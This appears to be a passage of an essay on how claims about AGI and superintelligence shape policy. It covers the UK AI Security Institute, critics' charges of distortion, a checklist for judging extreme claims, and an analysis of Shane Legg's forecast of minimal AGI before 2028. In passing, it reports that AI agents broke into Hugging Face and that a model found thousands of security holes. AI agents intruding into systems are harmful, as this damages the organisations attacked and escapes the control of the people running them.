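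Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed it. It contained no argument, probability or date. The statement was good evidence that prominent experts, including some with a commercial interest in AI, were worried, but weak evidence that they were right.

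On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted this statement in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute. He presented the claim more carefully than many of its supporters had, saying that some experts thought such a disaster would never happen and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He argued that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparation even if they were unlikely.

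The money came from a decision in April 2023, a month before the statement, when the government promised £100 million for a taskforce whose purposes included building British AI systems and getting people to use them. Over the summer the taskforce turned towards safety, and in November it became the institute. The extinction warnings therefore can't explain why Britain promised the money, but they probably help explain what it was spent on.

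The week after Sunak's speech, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit in Bletchley Park that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned bias and privacy. In 2023 the evidence for catastrophic cyberattacks by AI was thin. It is much stronger now that a model has found thousands of unknown security holes and AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. Even officials who thought superintelligence unlikely had good reason to want an institute that tests models for such abilities, because the tests could show whether they were wrong. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

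### The Manhattan Project that a commission asked for

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI before China did. The commission used "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as people in every cognitive field and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

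Their recommendation depended on the claims that somebody could build such a system fairly soon and that China was racing to do so. Experts disagreed about the first. The commissioners gave little evidence for the second, beyond China's general ambitions in AI. Chinese companies were competing, but by August 2026 there was no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI projects, as AI 2027 had predicted it would.

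The comparison with the atomic bomb also assumes that the government would know when it had succeeded. Cole Donovan, a former White House science official, raises this objection to the whole pursuit of superintelligence in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (2025). He points out that fusion researchers at least know what they are aiming for, while nobody has agreed on how to measure a superintelligence.

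It is harder to tell what led to the American task force of October 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Three weeks earlier, according to the Associated Press, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Public concern surged in between, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. That timing makes the warning a plausible influence, but the Hugging Face break-in and rivalry with China are plausible too. The difference matters for policy because officials who fear losing control of AI want companies to slow down, while those who fear China want them to speed up.

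### The charge of distortion

Critics see a pattern in such decisions. O'Shaughnessy (2023) raised the concern within months of the extinction statement, in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, gives one of the fullest versions in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), published in the magazine Noema. He argues that company leaders who warn of catastrophe while building the technology make themselves seem indispensable, and that the public then debates imaginary machines instead of the software that already times warehouse workers or decides whom the police watch.

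O'Sullivan's three legal examples support the argument unevenly. One is President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strictest requirements on companies training very large models. Trump had revoked it almost eleven months before the essay appeared. Another is the European Union's AI Act, which O'Sullivan concedes tries to regulate present harms. Most of its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and only part of the law deals with the most powerful general models.

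Britain fits the argument best. The institute's mandate centred on extreme risks, and O'Sullivan notes that members of the earlier taskforce had links to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises such risks. This shows influence, but not that the institute displaced protections for warehouse workers, which were already weak before ministers paid attention to superintelligence.

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can justify any cost. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. AI Now also argues that the idea of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse not to regulate, and that people who warn of extinction help the industry by making its products sound more powerful than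 they are.

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology blames belief in an all-powerful AGI for nearly the opposite result. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024), an early version of his argument, calls this belief a myth that diverts resources from the risks of particular applications and encourages overregulation and central control of the digital economy. The Journal of Cyber Policy published the paper in December 2025 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, with a subtitle calling AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Mueller argues that people wrongly attribute human desires, such as self-preservation, to machines and wrongly assume that a superior calculator could control factories, armies and institutions.

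Those are factual claims that evidence about AI agents can test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human desires to do damage, but they came nowhere close to controlling an institution.

The same belief about AGI could lead one government to regulate too much and another too little. But if AI Now counts every failure to regulate as distortion, and Mueller counts every new rule, nothing a government does could show that claims about AGI had not affected its policy. Critics therefore have to say in advance which decisions they expect the claims to change, and in which direction.

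*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives a plausible account of how claims about AI influence policy. Eryk Salvaggio, who has taken part in AI policy discussions, reports that sceptics there often apologise for sounding sceptical, and that people treat talk of corporate power as political but talk of "safety" as neutral. He thinks warnings about existential risk persuade lawmakers because they confirm what decades of science fiction have taught them. This is one observer's experience, but others at such meetings could easily say whether it matches theirs.

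### The reply that dismissal distorts too

Officials who listened to the doubters would have been wrong in a different way. In December 2025 Donovan described language models as "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". Within a year such models had helped to settle two Millennium Prize problems. Salvaggio had written in October 2025 that improvements in AI often came from design tricks that made the software seem more trustworthy. Those tricks may well have fooled some users, but they can't make the proof checker Lean accept a proof.

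AI Now relies on a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Policymakers should give this some weight, but surveyed researchers have also greatly underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, and superforecasters did worse than specialists on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The survey also doesn't settle the policymaker's question, because a system can be far from AGI and still find security holes faster than anyone can repair them.

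Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a different result from the same survey, in which 77% of researchers preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is a judgement about priorities, and the researchers can be right about it even if they are wrong about when AGI will arrive.

O'Sullivan says that since the 1950s experts have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and that the date keeps moving away. That was a fair description of the field for a long time, as Simon's forecasts show. But Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999, and it is now three years away instead of thirty. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

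The two mistakes also have different consequences. If officials take AGI too seriously, they may waste money, frighten people and neglect other problems, as Donovan fears for clean energy and climate monitoring. If they dismiss it, the government may have nobody who can test a new model when it needs to, and recruiting such people takes years. This is a stronger argument for a testing institute than for a Manhattan Project, which would cost far more and might speed up the danger that some of its supporters fear.

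### What researchers study and who pays for safety

Critics also say that the pursuit of AGI has narrowed research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from industry, policy and universities, describes six traps of making AGI the goal. For example, people use "AGI" in different senses, so researchers seem to agree on a goal when they don't. Vague goals also encourage bad science, since nobody can say which experiment would show progress. The paper recommends setting specific goals, pursuing several approaches at once and involving more disciplines. It explains how the goal of AGI could mislead a field but doesn't measure how far it has done so.

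In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers on a large public archive and found that their diversity had stopped growing. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range than academic ones but had more influence, and company researchers concentrated on deep learning at the expense of ethics and of uses such as health care. The study appeared two years before ChatGPT, so the recent excitement about AGI can't have caused these trends. Cheap computing power and the success of deep learning could have. Narrowing can also be good, if a field is dropping methods that work badly.

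The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022, on a broad definition that includes bias and reliability as well as loss of control. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that speculation about superintelligence influences computer science and supports an academic field of existential risk studies. It may do both, but with safety research at about 2% of papers, it had not taken over AI research by 2022.

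Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to AI safety, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. Private investors put about $67 billion into American AI companies that year, more than a thousand times as much. The comparison leaves out what companies spend on safety, which outsiders can't see. It also doesn't refute O'Sullivan's point about influence. A few million dollars can't redirect a global industry, but they can pay for many of the reports and advisers that a minister relies on, especially if nobody else is paying for any.

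The best direct test of the distraction argument measured public concern. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which worried them more throughout. Officials with fixed budgets might still behave differently, because money they spend on one risk is not available for the other.

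### What a finding of distortion would need

A claim distorts a decision when it moves the decision away from where it should have been. Showing this requires estimating what officials would have done without the claim. Suppose ministers in one country took up the extinction warnings of 2023 and ministers in a similar country ignored them. The figures below are invented.

| Country | Grants for research on present harms, 2022 | The same, 2024 |
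|---|---|---|
| Ministers took up the warnings | £100 million | £120 million |
| Ministers ignored them | £100 million | £135 million |

Spending rose by £20 million in the country that took up the warnings and by £35 million in the other, so the warnings may have reduced spending on this research by £15 million. Someone who looked only at the first country would conclude that nobody had been distracted. If the figure in the bottom right-hand corner were £110 million, the same reasoning would suggest that the warnings had increased spending by £10 million, perhaps by drawing attention to AI in general. The method works only if spending in the two countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is easier to believe if it had done so for several years before 2023.

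Haigh's membership figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. AI research lost favour with funders on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1970s, but the American AI community kept growing, so the loss of favour can't have been as destructive as is usually claimed. A better test of Lighthill's influence would compare British spending on AI with British spending on other branches of computing before and after 1973.

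The comparison shows that a claim had an effect, but not whether the effect was for the worse. That depends on what the money would have achieved elsewhere, judged on the evidence officials had at the time. By that standard, Lighthill's doubts about general intelligence were reasonable in 1973 and stayed reasonable for decades. The cuts were harder to defend even then, because a council that expects no result for 25 years still needs some people who will notice if that expectation is wrong.

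## A procedure for checking an extreme claim

The eight questions below are for someone who reads that machines will match people by the end of next year, and who may have only ten minutes and no technical training to judge the claim. Lighthill had two months and a research council's help to judge what AI researchers had promised. The questions begin with what anyone can settle from the speaker's words, because readers need to be able to state a claim before they can weigh the evidence for it.

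1. What exactly is the speaker claiming, and is it a statement about the present, a forecast or an argument? A present ability calls for a test that others can repeat, a forecast needs a date, and an argument is as good as its weakest step. Speakers slide between the three, so take them apart first. Do it fairly, since a loose remark usually has a sensible reading as well as a silly one.
2. How does the speaker define the main terms? People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Vague terms are no proof of bad faith, though, because researchers often settle their definitions late.
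3. What would show the claim to be false, and by when? If every outcome fits, believing the claim helps nobody to plan. Some honest claims do badly on this question, including probabilities and warnings about disasters that nobody should wait to see.
4. Is the evidence public, and who has checked it? One stranger who repeats the test counts for more than a hundred newspapers that repeat the announcement. Companies can have honest reasons for secrecy, so hidden evidence is a reason to withhold belief, which is different from disbelieving.
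5. Is there a duller explanation? Weil's ten breakthroughs were old papers that GPT-5 had found. The dull explanation needs evidence too, and critics who dismissed GPT-5's search as scraping missed how hard it had been.
6. What is the speaker's record, and who graded it? Kurzweil's 86% fell to 42% when volunteers did the marking. Skill on one subject may not carry over to another, and a newcomer has no record at all.
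7. What does the speaker gain from being believed? A motive makes someone's word weigh less but doesn't make it false. Company leaders had the most to gain from optimism about AI, and Todd still found them closer to the truth about recent progress than superforecasters.
8. What follows for action if the claim stays uncertain? Many decisions come out the same at 20% as at 60%, and then nobody has to settle the matter. The danger lies in multiplying an enormous harm by an invented probability, which can justify almost anything.

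### Choosing between experts who disagree

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) discusses how a layperson who can't follow the technical reasons should choose between two experts who contradict each other. It lists five things to go on: how each expert argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree, what people who assess experts think of each one (degrees and prizes are a rough sign of this), each one's interests or biases, and how often each has been right before.

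A layperson watching two experts argue can notice that one answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman thought this gave some indirect evidence, but a smooth debater may only have had more practice.

Counting the experts who endorse a claim can overstate the evidence for it. If a guru's followers would believe whatever the guru taught, true or false, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. By Bayes' rule, endorsements from three such experts who judged the claim independently multiply the odds that it is true by 64. If all three took the view from one teacher without checking it, their endorsements multiply the odds by only 4. Most experts are somewhere in between, since they learn from one another but would also reject some of the false things they hear.

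On interests, Goldman cited a comparison of economic studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by the drug's maker reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for studies with other sponsors. A favourable verdict from a study funded by the drug's maker is therefore weak evidence, while an unfavourable one is unusually strong evidence.

Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the layperson's best evidence. He argued that people who can't judge an expert's current statements can still judge some of the old ones, because technical statements can become plain with time. Few people can check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse years away, but on the day anybody under a clear sky can see whether it was right.

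Other philosophers have objected that using these tests well also takes expertise. A layperson has to know which prizes matter, whether two experts are really independent, and whether an old question resembles the new one. This is a good reason to expect the tests to help only modestly. The objection is weaker when the tests are used to catch gross errors, since asking Weil who had written the ten solutions took no mathematics.

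Expert consensus can also be slow. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers because they feared academic colleagues would label them cranks. When people hide a view, a count of published opinions will understate its support. Consensus is most useful on findings that experts have had time to test. It is least useful for predicting how fast a field is about to move, as shown by the surveyed researchers' forecast that AI would not solve a Millennium-level problem until about 2054.

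### Leaving the page

Goldman's advice assumes that the reader knows who the experts are, which is often hard to tell online. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University (2019) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, the participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

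All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site the more reliable, compared with half of the historians and only a fifth of the students. The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and studied its logo, layout, references and web address, all of which a site's owner controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what other people had written about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. They also looked down the whole list of search results before clicking on one, and reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

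The study was small, and fact-checkers do this for a living, but other people can learn the habit. Wineburg and colleagues later had teachers in one American school district teach it in six 50-minute lessons in high-school government classes. They tested 499 students before and after, some from those classes and some from matched classes without the lessons. Students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources.

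Lateral reading works best on organisations with a history. When a claim is an hour old, a search will mostly turn up copies of the announcement, so it is sensible to wait a day or two. On the evening Weil announced his ten solutions, the useful page was Bloom's website. Lateral reading identifies who is making a claim, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

### Shane Legg's 65%

According to the news site Digg, Shane Legg said on 25 November 2026 that the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 was more than half, and provisionally put it at 65%. Legg co-founded DeepMind, is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and helped popularize the term AGI. In September he also became a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, the company's new platform for essays on AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

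Legg's 65% forecast is separate from an argument he often makes alongside it. In the Google DeepMind podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres per second, while a data centre can use 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but it can't be used to predict a date, because nobody knows which program would put the extra power to good use.

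Legg counts a system as minimal AGI if it can at least do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI, which he expects three to six years later, would also be capable of exceptional feats, such as developing a new theory in physics. He says he has tried several times to define superintelligence and found serious problems with every attempt.

Other forecasters use "AGI" to mean different things. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, meaning human-level ability across a broad range of cognition, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone grade the AGI 2027 forecast?"), complains that the State of AI Report's latest list of predictions ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define it, and contrasts this with the strict wording that the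 LEAP expert panel received.

| Forecaster | What the system must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | The cognitive things people can typically do | About 65% before 2028 |
| AI 2027 team, November 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Match people across a broad range of cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
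| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | Outdo a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | Not defined | 2027 |

Differing definitions of AGI explain only part of the spread in forecasts. The AI 2027 team uses a demanding definition and still expects AGI about as early as Legg does.

Sceptics think Legg's bar is too low, but the test he has described for minimal AGI is harder than the name suggests. Legg had written that some people now want a bar that most humans would fail, and Marcus answered in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that Legg had lowered the basketball rim. In Legg's test, the system first takes thousands of tasks on which people's typical performance is known, and one failure rules it out. Then a team gets a month or more to probe the system, with access to its inner workings, and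 the system fails if the team finds any cognitive task that people can typically do and it can't.

Suppose the first stage has 5,000 tasks and the system gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If one wrong answer counts as a failure, its chance of passing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. No human would pass either, since everyone is bad at something most people can do. A more lenient and sensible reading compares average scores on each kind of task. Burnell's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes a Google DeepMind scheme that would suit this reading. It divides intelligence into ten faculties and measures each on tasks the developers have held back from the system.

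The forecast has a clear deadline, 31 December 2027, which is a year earlier than the one Legg gave in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then that there was a 50% chance of AGI "by 2028", and joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong (Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*). His earlier deadline therefore included the whole of 2028. The new forecast also gives a higher probability.

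### What outsiders can check

Nobody can rerun a personal estimate, but people can check how far present systems have come. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds where the player must work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. Quoting only one of these scores can make the model look mediocre or fully developed, depending on which is chosen.

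Legg said in the same month that it was too early to declare AGI. The year before, he had named the abilities he found missing, such as learning a new job over weeks and reasoning about pictures (for instance, seeing that the car that looks smaller is actually larger but further away). In the DeepMind Institute's launch essay, he and his co-authors write that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks and that they expect the gaps to close soon.

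One dull explanation for the 65% is habit, since Legg has talked about 2028 for seventeen years. His own old numbers make it possible to test this. In a 2011 blog post he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, those are 13 and 16 years. For such a curve

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{peak}} = e^{3\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{median} = \text{peak} \times e^{\sigma^2}$$

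where σ sets the width. The ratio 16/13 gives σ = 0.37 and a median of 14.9 years, which is late 2026. The curve puts 57.4% of the probability before 2028 and 49.8% before Legg's announcement. AGI had not arrived by then, so the chance left for the following thirteen months is

$$\frac{0.574 - 0.498}{1 - 0.498} \approx 0.15$$

If Legg had learned nothing since 2011 except that AGI hadn't come yet, he should now say about 15%, so habit can't explain his 65%. To justify that increase, developments in AI since 2011 must be about ten times as likely if AGI arrives early as if it doesn't.

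Some of it does. AI systems have proved famous theorems, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled. But both are strongest on work where a computer can check the answer, and the gaps Legg named are mostly elsewhere. Multiplying the odds by four would raise the 15% to 41%, and multiplying them by two would raise it to 26%.

### His record and his interests

On the podcast, Legg said that anyone could find his 50–50 forecast for 2028 on his blog from 2009. Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave a similar forecast, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average and 2018 to 2036 as the range he was 90% sure of. The explicit "50% by 2028" comes from a 2011 interview, in which he also gave 10% by 2018 and 90% by 2050. The two forecasts are slightly inconsistent, because being 90% sure of a range ending in 2036 implies at least 90% by 2036, not 2050. Still,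 he did not invent the forecast after the fact, since Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, repeated the numbers from his post.

The host, Hannah Fry, told listeners that Legg had "had a habit of being right", but she was speaking on his employer's podcast. The anonymous website AGIRecord made the opposite mistake. Its page *Shane Legg* marks his 2011 forecast as wrong because 2018 passed without AGI, although he had given that date only a 10% chance. The page also quotes a sentence from him that isn't in the interview it cites, which a reader can check by opening the interview.

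Some of his other forecasts can now be checked. In 2009 he expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The record at the end of 2020 was 0.44 × 10¹⁸, and a machine passed his figure in 2022. In 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. The closest match was DeepMind's own Gato, released in 2022, which could not process sound. Both forecasts had the right direction but ran two or three years late. That is a good record for ten-year forecasts, but a similar delay would make him miss a deadline thirteen months away.

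When Legg published his 2009 forecast, the researcher Carl Shulman asked in the comments how he could be 90% sure of his range when equally able people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing had similar estimates, but admitted that he had probably been selective about whom he asked. His agreement with Kurzweil is not independent either. Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001 after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. He added his own prediction that in the 2020s people could train a system on more data than a human encounters in a lifetime, which has come true. But his view still rests partly on Kurzweil's argument, so treating the two men's views as separate evidence counts the shared part twice.

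Legg benefits when people believe in AGI, because his employer sells AI and competes for the people who build it. Money can't explain why he made the forecast, because he published it before he co-founded DeepMind, when it could have harmed an academic career. But money may explain why someone with his views holds his post. People who expected AGI soon were the most likely to start companies to build it, so the founders of such companies are a sample of optimists, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Legg's caution in September counts in his favor, though the model he declined to call AGI belonged to a competitor.

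### What to believe before 2028

The probability depends on what would count as minimal AGI.

| Reading of "minimal AGI before 2028" | Sensible probability |
|---|---|
| Prominent people in the industry say that AGI has arrived | Has happened already |
| A system does almost all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, going by average scores | About 40%, and anything from 25% to 65% is reasonable |
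| Outsiders run Legg's two-stage test in full, and a system passes it before the deadline | Under 10% |

The 40% is a tentative judgement. It comes from taking the 15% that Legg's old curve gives, multiplying the odds by four for the progress since, and leaving room for him to be right, since he can see unreleased models and the public can't. If outside testers showed in the spring of 2027 that a system could learn an unfamiliar office job over several weeks as well as a new employee, 40% would be too low. If the best systems were still misjudging simple pictures that autumn, 15% would be more reasonable.

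Readers can be much more confident that Legg's claim is an ordinary forecast and not pseudoscience, because it has a probability, a deadline, a definition and a proposed test. It still lacks an independent judge. Legg could name a group outside Google to run the test and agree beforehand to accept its result.

Most decisions that depend on the forecast don't require an exact probability. Legg told the heads of leading British universities that every department should work out what cheap machine intelligence would mean for its subject. That takes a few meetings and is worth doing at a probability of 25%. Closing a translation degree would be hard to reverse, and even a 65% probability is a weak reason to do it, because by Legg's account minimal AGI would not necessarily transform the world.

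Anyone who settles on a figure should write it down with the date. If 2027 ends without minimal AGI, a reader who said 40% will have a Brier score of 0.16 and Legg will have 0.42. If it arrives by then, the reader will have 0.36 and Legg 0.12.
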